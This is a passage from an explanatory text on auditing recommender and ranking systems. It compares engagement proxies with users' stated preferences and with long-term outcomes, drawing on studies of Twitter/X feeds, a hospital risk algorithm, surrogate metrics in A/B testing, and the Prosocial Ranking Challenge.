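Carroll and colleagues could calculate how badly a recommender served Bob because they had written his preferences themselves. Nobody has a list of preferences for the users of a working service, but an auditor can measure the target in a second way and see where the results disagree with the proxy signal the system uses. For example, if a service ranks its feed by predicted clicks and replies, the auditor might ask users whether they wanted to see each post.

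The auditor also needs a baseline for comparison. If users dislike a third of the posts in their feed, the ranking may be at fault, or they may follow accounts that publish many posts they dislike. Comparing the feed with what the same person would have seen under a simpler rule helps separate these explanations. As in the laboratory studies, the second measure is also a proxy, so where it differs from the first, the auditor has to argue for one as closer to the target.

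### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of this kind, run on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and covered the page so the person could not see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

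Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the author's opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about their own political side and the other one.

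The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological feed. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
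| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

An earlier version of the paper gives some of these results as percentages. In Twitter's ranked feed, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. The figures for hostility were 46 and 38 per cent.

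Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, so the ranking was clearly better by that measure. But it was barely better overall at giving users what they said they wanted, and it was worse for political tweets. A company that surveyed users only about their feed as a whole could easily have missed the result for political tweets, because the overall result was slightly positive.

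One of the researchers' preregistered predictions was wrong. They expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms choose algorithms that bring users back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions. The ranking apparently favoured tweets that provoked a reaction, pleasant or not.

Each participant's two feeds came from the same account, so people's choices of whom to follow can't easily explain the results. But Twitter's ranking influences those choices over time and gives users a reason to write the kind of tweet it favours. The chronological feed therefore contained some of the algorithm's effects, so the comparison may understate them. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats.

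Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, so they could not say whether the effects last. They cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties over up to three months. A later experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, found that turning on the ranked feed may move people's political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the change persisted after users went back to a chronological feed.

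### Letting users' answers do the ranking

The Twitter researchers next built an alternative feed from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. From the twenty or so tweets collected for each person, they kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those selected by Twitter's ranking.

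Most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents as before, and it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Contrary to what critics of "filter bubbles" would expect, Twitter's ranking had raised opponents' share of political tweets from 11 per cent in the chronological feed to 16 per cent in the ranked one. The share from the reader's own side was similar in both feeds, at 48 and 50 per cent.

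A small change in the rule largely avoided this trade-off. Suppose a user wants six of the twenty tweets, is indifferent to nine and rejects five. A ten-tweet feed would include the six she wants and any four of the nine. Choosing the four least hostile makes the feed no worse by her own answers. When the researchers broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the user's own side did not rise.

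This was a simulation with about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. Users might accept polite tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more. The simulation also used each person's actual answer about each tweet. A real service would have to predict most of those answers, so its feed would match them less closely.

### Replies to posts people dislike

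In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' general values with the values expressed in their feeds to find which behaviour led the algorithm away from what users want. A survey about single posts cannot show this. They studied 715 American users of X, chosen in September and October 2024 to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party.

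Participants rated the importance of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, from a list psychologists have tested in many cultures. A language model trained on human judgements estimated how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from an account the participant followed more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed. The algorithm tended to promote posts about obeying rules, the security of society and tradition, and demote posts about caring and protecting nature.

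The researchers compared the order of each person's values with the order of the values in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| That the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| That they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
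| That they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| That they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed, liked and reposted in line with their values, but their values had little bearing on which posts they replied to. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures support this only for replies, and only weakly and among Democrats.

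Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of participants' engagement, but Epstein and colleagues put the weight X's algorithm gave a predicted reply at up to 27 times that of a predicted like, about half of Messing's figure. Even at 27 to 1, a user's 7 replies would outweigh her 93 likes, by 189 points to 93. If she replies mainly to argue, such an algorithm would show her more posts to argue with, and her replies to those would count as further evidence that she wants them.

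This explanation is plausible but has little direct support so far. The data on participants' own behaviour contained only 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and about 65 of those acts (6.8 per cent) were replies. The researchers say an experiment is still needed to test whether replies cause the mismatch. In their replication, the correlation between the algorithm's choices and users' values was again negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04. The difference between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that X works against everyone's values.

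Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies was the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. In July 2026, X gave a predicted reply 15 times as much weight if a friend had written the post. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but did not explain how X measured it.

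General values are also a less reliable guide to the target than a survey about each post, because people may want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares deeply about nature may want to read about a plan to drain a wetland, and perhaps argue with the person who proposed it.

### Recommendations people put up with

A recommender can also waste users' time with things that only looked interesting. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, use the word "tolerance" for cases where a user opens a recommendation, continues for a while and finds that she didn't want it. Each of these cases still counts as a success if the system is judged by clicks.

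Two surveys of readers of a Chinese website for software developers produced 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. About 59 per cent said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time after such an experience, and 70 per cent said they would eventually leave a platform where it kept happening. The questions described the experience in negative terms and asked people to predict their own behaviour, so the 70 per cent figure is probably too high.

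The researchers therefore looked at what people did. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that didn't lead the user to buy an item, save it or add it to the basket. On the video app Kuaishou, they looked for people who watched only a small share of each video. In both cases, users who did this more in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. This is only a correlation. Someone already losing interest in an app will probably both watch less of each video and open fewer videos.

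A set of A/B tests on a Chinese video service gives better evidence. The service had trained its ranking model to treat every click as a success. The new version counted a click fully only if the user watched a larger share of the video than their own average. For the first two test groups, the model treated all other clicks as failures, while for the last two it treated them as weak successes, with less weight the further the viewing fell below that average. Each group had 80,000 users, and the tests ran for a week.

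| Treatment of short views | Change in users returning next day | Change in time on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, first group | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failure, second group | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak success, first group | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak success, second group | +0.58% | −1.77% |

People in three of the four groups spent less time on the service, but people in all four came back slightly more often. Daily changes in return visits ranged from −1.82 to +2.70 per cent, so no single week is convincing, but the results together are more persuasive because returns rose on 21 of the 28 days. A designer who judged the new model by time spent would have rejected it.

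The label is crude, however, because many of the videos a user watches must fall below her own average, including some she enjoyed but left early once she had learned what she needed. Zou and colleagues did not ask these users whether they were more satisfied, and people can also return the next day out of habit. Their result shows that two behavioural signals can conflict and gives some reason to trust the slower one.

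### When spending stood in for illness

The same kind of audit can find a faulty proxy in a system that isn't meant to satisfy preferences. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from specialist nurses. The target was medical need, but the developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, which is easy to measure from insurance records.

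The researchers had records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital, and used the number of active chronic illnesses as their second measure. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

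The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking only the accuracy of its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. The error came from using cost as a proxy for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had more difficulty getting care, so the software underestimated their needs.

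To see how much the choice of proxy mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same patients' data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They then worked with the software's manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84 per cent.

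The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy, because it includes only illnesses a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may understate their needs too. The researchers partly guarded against this error by also comparing test results, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found Black patients sicker at the same score. Auditors of social networks have no comparable physical measurement.

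### Estimating value from many behaviours

The hospital could practically replace its proxy because it already had a better measure for most patients. A social network has a vast number of clicks but very few direct statements of what people want, so it needs a way to use the statements to interpret the clicks. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt developed a method for doing this at Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020).

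Milli, Belli and Hardt borrowed the approach from social scientists, who measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality and political ideology. The designer defines value, then treats it as a hidden quantity that influences everything a user does with a post. She also needs one behaviour whose relation to value she is willing to assume, which they call the anchor. Their anchor was "See less often", an option in a menu beside each tweet.

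In its simplest form, the reasoning needs two assumptions. Nobody chooses "See less often" for a tweet she values. And among people who don't value a tweet, the chance of choosing it is the same whatever else they did with the tweet. Then, for any other behaviour,

P(chooses "See less often" | behaviour) = P(does not value the tweet | behaviour) × P(chooses it | does not value the tweet)

As a made-up example, suppose that 2 per cent of people who don't value a tweet choose the option. Dividing the logged rates by 0.02 then gives estimates of value.

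| Behaviour | Share who also choose "See less often" | Estimated share who don't value the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the tweet | 0.02% | 1% |
| Stays on it for two minutes | 0.4% | 20% |
| Replies to it | 0.8% | 40% |

The anchor supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. The designer no longer has to guess how many likes a reply is worth, because the log and the anchor together imply an answer. However, the designer cannot get the figure of 2 per cent from the log. If only 1 per cent of dissatisfied users choose the option, the estimates in the last column double but keep their order, which may be enough to improve a ranking.

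The second assumption is more doubtful. Someone who has just written an angry reply is already using the buttons around the tweet, so she may be more likely to open the menu than someone who dislikes a tweet and scrolls past. Replies would then look worse than they are, and silent scrolling would look better. The first assumption can also fail, since a football fan might hide a tweet about a match she hasn't watched yet. A designer can extend the model to cover such cases, but each addition is another assumption about people that the designer cannot confirm from the log.

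### How far to trust what people say

The Twitter audit and the anchor method both treat people's deliberate statements as closer to the target than their behaviour. Economists have often relied on behaviour instead, because people give up nothing when they answer a question, and their answers may not predict what they do.

Few people answer surveys, and a service can ask about only a tiny share of the posts it shows, so it trains a model to predict the answers people would have given. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already do this, and that using such surveys in ranking can bring users back more often. But the predictions come from a reward model, so overoptimisation is a risk here too. The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. For these reasons, most platforms still rely mainly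 on engagement.

Some people may also say they want calm and accurate news because they know they are supposed to. The Twitter results are some evidence that this is not the full explanation. Participants rejected hostility towards their own side but kept about as much hostility towards the other side as Twitter's ranking had given them. If they had been trying to appear fair-minded, they would presumably have rejected both.

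The concern is greater for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026). Young Americans had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts while the researchers recorded what they engaged with. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage with such posts more.

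The researchers analysed only 20 people, aged 19 to 24, after excluding four others who showed no gap between coins and behaviour, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The test for a gap was also easy to meet, because participants only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or none. Anyone who spread ten coins almost evenly over eight posts would have given most of them one coin.

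The interviews are more informative about what people mean by a good feed. Each participant arranged posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, while explaining the choices to a researcher. Kim and colleagues chose this task so that people would worry less about how they appeared. The participants' feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did, and they put more reliable sources near the top. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy theory post and then being shown many more.

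The third objection is that feeds built on stated preferences may become narrower. The evidence is mixed. Milli and colleagues found that such feeds contained fewer posts from political opponents, but the feeds in the interviews were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. A Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which the Twitter paper discusses, found that engagement ranking increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this effect.

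Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers asked. A user can reject each of five posts by her opponents and still think a feed should contain some of their views. A survey about single posts records the five rejections but not her preference about the whole feed. People who arrange a complete feed can express that preference, though those in the interviews were arranging one for someone else.

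Another way to find out what users want from a whole feed is to let them set its priorities. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave users a slider for each of the 19 values in the X audit. The resulting rankings were almost unrelated to the engagement rankings of the same posts (average correlation 0.06). In tests, people recognised feeds that reflected their chosen values 73 per cent of the time with one slider in use and 62 per cent with several, so finer control made the result harder for users to check. Epstein, who worked on both projects, told 404 Media that value-based feeds could also become echo chambers, but speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views.

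Stated preferences can also mislead because people may approve of something whose faults they cannot see, as with sycophantic advice. None of these audits tested for this weakness. Asking users works best for things they can judge themselves, such as whether a post was worth their time.

### Restricting agents to explicit feedback

Regulators could forbid agents to learn from behaviour in areas where it misleads them. Cristianini proposes that agents should learn only from "explicit, direct and voluntary communications from the user" in services where there is reason to suspect addiction or filter bubbles. He would also consider banning the use of psychological profiles to predict how someone will react to a suggestion. He accepts that such rules would raise costs and make systems less accurate and harder to use, and thinks society should decide domain by domain whether they are worthwhile.

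Cristianini also suggests that services make clear which actions are messages to other people and which are instructions to the agent. This bears on the X audit because a user who replies to a post is addressing its author, but the recommender uses the reply as a signal of what to show her. She could then argue with a politician without requesting more of his posts.

If regulators applied his proposal strictly, the drawbacks would be larger than it suggests. Milli, Belli and Hardt need clicks and likes as well as the anchor, because "See less often" gives no information about most tweets. A ban on implicit feedback would rule out this careful use of behaviour along with careless ones. It would also still let an agent maximise ratings, with the problems that flattery creates.

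Two American states have passed laws that restrict the use of behaviour in feeds for minors. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act became law in June 2024, and California's SB 976 in September. Both forbid a platform to give a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York defines this as a feed that selects or orders other users' posts "based, in whole or in part, on information associated with the user" or the user's device. California's definition also covers information that the user provides. Both laws exempt search results and posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow, among other things.

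Cristianini would let an agent learn from a "like" if the user meant it as an instruction, but under these laws a platform that used a minor's past likes to choose posts from strangers would appear to be providing an addictive feed. The laws are otherwise narrower, since they don't restrict adults' feeds and a parent can lift the restriction.

New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published proposed rules in September 2025. In California, a trade association for internet companies challenged SB 976 as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the law's restrictions on feeds but blocked a separate provision about showing minors how many likes a post has. From 1 January 2027, the law says platforms must take reasonable steps to establish whether a user is a minor. Until then,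 they need only act on what they actually know.

For many young users, the likely replacement for an algorithmic feed is a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Milli and colleagues compared the two on Twitter. Participants rated the chronological posts only 0.06 standard deviations lower than the posts Twitter had selected, and they rated the chronological feed's political posts higher than Twitter's political selections. If teenagers feel the same way, they would lose little by their own account, but everyone in that audit was at least 18.

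## Long field experiments and the choice of a proxy for later outcomes

Audits measure a feed at one moment, but most platforms judge their success over months or years, and they have to choose between versions of a product long before those results are in. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded about this problem at a day-long workshop. In the paper's standard case, a company has changed its ranking algorithm and wants to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how the change will affect the number of daily users in six months.

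Waiting for later outcomes is rarely practical. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Training a recommender directly on return visits is also difficult, because these visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*).

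### Predicting a later outcome from early signals

An A/B test assigns users to groups at random, so any difference between the groups' averages that is too large to be luck must come from the change being tested.

A surrogate is an early measurement that predicts the effect of a change on a later outcome. A surrogate index combines one or more early signals into a single prediction:

surrogate index = expected later outcome, given the early signals

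The company calculates the index for every user in the test, averages it within each group, and uses the difference between the averages to estimate the later effect.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, the change must affect the later outcome only through the early signals, so that two users with the same signals have the same expected later outcome whichever version they saw. Second, no factor outside the index may affect both the early signals and the later outcome. Third, the relationship between the signals and the later outcome must be the same in the new test as in the data the company used to estimate it.

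Here is an example with invented numbers in which the first assumption fails. A video service wants to predict how many days a month people will use it in six months' time. Its past data support the rule

active days in month six = 10 + 0.1 × minutes watched per day in week one

It then tests a version that gives a higher rank to videos with misleading titles.

| Version | Minutes per day, week one | Predicted active days, month six | Actual active days, month six |
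|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| New | 44 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

The four extra minutes add 0.4 days, as the rule predicts. But users also learn to distrust the titles, which reduces use by a full day, and viewing time in the first week doesn't reflect that loss. This is the surrogate paradox, in which the early measure rises and the later outcome falls, although the two are normally positively correlated. Adding a second signal could correct the index. If the new version makes people abandon two more videos a day, and each of these is associated with half a day less use in month six, the prediction drops to 13.4 days.

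Averaging can produce the same paradox even if watching more never makes anyone use the app less. Suppose half the users watch for 60 minutes a day and open the app on 28 days a month, while the other half watch for 20 minutes and open it on 10 days. A new version raises the heavy users to 72 minutes, but they already open the app almost every day and stay at 28 days. It cuts the light users to 14 minutes and 7 days. Average viewing rises from 40 to 43 minutes, but average use falls from 19 days to 17.5. An index that assumes a straight-line relationship between minutes and days predicts that use will rise, while one that fits a curve to individual users can correctly predict the fall.

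### How well early results predict later ones

Most of the workshop's participants did not consider reversals a common problem. A change that raises a measure in the short run usually raises it in the long run too.

The largest public test of this comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, took 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the existing ones, and checked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63. They predicted each user's daily average over 63 days from the same measure on each of the first 14:

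predicted average = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + … + b₁₄Y₁₄

where Y₁ is the measure on day one, and so on. The two sets of conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes do very little. At two months, about 79 per cent of the versions showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right that often. The early index found no significant effect in about 86.5 per cent of cases. If both shares are right, the two methods disagreed on at least about 7.5 per cent of the versions, so they agreed on at most about 92.5 per cent.

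For every 100 versions that Netflix would have launched on two months of data, the early index selected 65. It also selected about 17 that the later data did not support, but never one that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running 53 per cent more tests, and a two-week cycle leaves room for up to four times as many. They conclude that faster testing is probably worth the errors. The comparison is biased towards agreement, because the first 14 days account for 22 per cent of the 63-day average. It also can't detect reactions that take longer than two months.

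Netflix's method used the early value of a measure to predict its later value. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate, and report that more elaborate indexes often fail to beat it. An autosurrogate works badly where the outcome has no early version. Someone who books one holiday a year will probably book nothing during a one-week test, so a travel site has to look for signs of intent instead.

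Companies find it easier to predict the direction of an effect than its size. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7 per cent soon after the start but by only 2.5 per cent in the long run. Other effects grow. On Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of playing more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If it approaches that final effect smoothly, then

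share of the final effect after t days = 1 − 0.5^(t/30)

A seven-day test would show about 15 per cent of the effect and a 14-day test about 28 per cent. A company that took the seven-day figure as final would get the sign right but might reject a worthwhile change as too small.

### When worse service raises activity

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they needed, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now better compared with the search results. Microsoft measured Bing's progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so by those measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

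Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

In an A/B test, the experimenters decide how many users each group has. Users may make more queries per session because they are struggling, or fewer because they have given up. That leaves sessions per user as the measure to raise, which Kohavi and colleagues recommend because satisfied users come back more often. Suppose a user normally has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. A search engine bug raises this to 2.3 queries per session, or 23 in total. If she later cuts back to eight sessions a month, the total falls to 18.4.

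Kohavi and colleagues expected people to leave gradually but did not keep the bug running to find out. A later experiment at Bing tested this by deliberately making results worse, and Sigerson and colleagues list it among cases where early and late results pointed in opposite directions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of an earlier workshop, describes further cases.

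| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing made its results less relevant | Users worked harder to refine their searches | They lost confidence and came back less often |
| Facebook used fewer measures of quality when ranking posts for a random group of users | After one month, more activity on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, less activity |
| YouTube lowered the rank of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, 0.5% less viewing time | After three months, more viewing time than in the comparison group |
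| Facebook sent users only the notifications it considered relevant | Less time spent at first | After a year, more time spent than in the comparison group |

In the Facebook ranking experiment, most of the difference came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and pages built to show adverts. After a month, an engineer would have had good statistical grounds for switching those terms off for everyone.

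Few details of these cases are public. Cunningham and colleagues took the one-month figures for the Facebook ranking experiment from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a book, and they don't say how large the later fall was. Participants at the 2026 workshop thought that reversals are overrepresented in the literature because they make interesting reading. In 2012, Microsoft reported that it could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But companies usually stop a test when the early results are clearly bad, so they seldom learn whether those results would have recovered.

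The reversals occur in recognisable kinds of experiment. The experts named changes to the quality or relevance of content, attempts to make more money from people who play games, and some price tests. A company that can run only a few long experiments should probably use them for these cases.

### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

The easiest way to build a surrogate index is to search the logs for early behaviour that correlates with later use. But people with a lot of free time watch more this week and also return more next month, so viewing time will appear to cause an effect that free time produced. Researchers compared estimates from this kind of data with the results of a 21-month experiment on Pandora's adverts. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

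Past A/B tests avoid this problem because free time doesn't influence which version a user gets. If changes that led people to save more posts tended to raise later use, and changes that led to more clicks did not, saves are the better surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that companies should learn their surrogates from experiments where they can. Indexes learned from logs can still be useful, and two organisations found that theirs usually led to the same launch decisions as the later outcome.

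Many companies have too few long experiments to learn from. An index with five signals needs at least five experiments, and noise can mislead even a company that has hundreds. If a company ran 100 tests in which both groups received the same product, some treatment groups would by luck contain keener users, who watch more in the first week and return more in the sixth month. The measured early and late effects would then be closely related across tests, although there were no real effects. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random into halves and compare the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other, so that the same chance difference between users can't influence both measurements.

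Netflix has enough past experiments to use such methods. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a proxy metric that Netflix built from these experiments, a weighted sum of several measures. The researchers used 123 past tests to estimate how well the company would have done if it had used the new metric instead of the old one to decide which changes to launch. The new metric did better in this comparison, and Netflix adopted it.

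Companies with less data can draw on the experience of others. Participants in the 2024 workshop reported that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for later use than quick ones. Pinterest built a recommender around one such action, returning to a saved post. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), the number of active users in its test rose by about 0.1 per cent.

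A surrogate can stop working once teams try to raise it, even if good experiments supported it. One participant in the 2026 workshop described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the link came from changes that had made people want to return, which the notification doesn't do. This is causal Goodhart across a whole company, with product teams in place of the algorithm. Participants preferred simple surrogates partly because managers stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved.

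### Asking people whether they will return

Surveys can also provide early signals, since what people say they prefer is an alternative proxy to what they do. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 per cent. Meta added the model's predictions to its ranking and judged each use of them a success because retention, its measure of whether users come back, improved.

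Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, also at Meta, wrote a survey question to predict return visits. It asks people how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. They gathered 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether a person's answer about a single video improved predictions of whether that person would return the next day, compared with a basic model that already used 28 days of the person's behaviour.

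| Information available to the model | Accuracy for all users | Accuracy for users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return for more like this" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Ranking by predicted answers to that question raised sessions per user by 0.030 per cent in a 14-day A/B test, with a margin of error of 0.026. The effect on return visits was therefore tiny and only just distinguishable from zero. Other signals improved more clearly, with users pressing "not interested" 2.6 per cent less and reporting 1.36 per cent less content.

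Answers to the question about interests did not help predict which users would return, yet Meta says that ranking by predicted answers to it improved retention. Both findings can be true, because answers that don't predict who returns can still help identify what brings users back. A company that chose surrogates by correlation alone would therefore have discarded a question that its experiments supported.

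Bakhshi and colleagues have narrowed their claims for the survey since the first version of the paper. In the 2025 abstract, they wrote that clicks and likes fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version published in 2026, they say only that these signals fail to capture whether a recommendation supports a future return, and they acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day experiment do not establish effects on what users gain over a longer period. The narrower claim fits the survey question better, because someone who wishes she could give up an app can truthfully answer that she is very likely to return.

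### Six months with altered feeds

Researchers outside the companies can measure later outcomes unrelated to retention. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension changed Americans' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, and the experiment ran for six months. One alternative promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political range.

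Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. An index of people's experiences on the platforms, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly, worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

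Time spent would have been a poor proxy for any of these outcomes. By that measure, the same changes succeeded on X and failed on Facebook. The version that added news was among the best at reducing hostility but had the worst effect on users' experiences, so those two outcomes can't serve as proxies for each other either.

The experiment also illustrates what a long study costs in participants.

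| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Kept the extension for at least a week and entered the analysis | 9,386 |
| Completed the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Completed the final survey | 3,739 |

Stray and colleagues had planned for up to 12,000 people at the end. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely. However, only 22 per cent of those who installed the extension answered the final survey, and people willing to keep it on a desktop computer for months may react differently from other users. The extension also didn't change what they saw on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller. A company that changes its own ranking avoids both problems, though it can't easily survey users who have left.

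### When the recommender learns from the experiment

The surrogate assumptions suit a one-time, fixed change, but a recommender keeps learning from what its users do. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) examine a case in which this continued learning seems to have mattered more than the change itself. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped for each user once one clip had appeared.

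The boost therefore affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app serves a typical user each day. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. In each of the eight weeks after the boost ended, its late-night use was still between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent higher.

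Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some people's taste for celebrity videos because it rarely showed them any and so had little evidence of that taste. The reminders produced new evidence, and the recommender changed what it served. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations given to games was 3.9 per cent larger in the treatment group than in the control group. The share for anime was 2.5 per cent larger, and the share for books was 2.4 per cent smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained the most. People who never opened the app at night showed no change in their use, as one would expect if the boost caused the effect.

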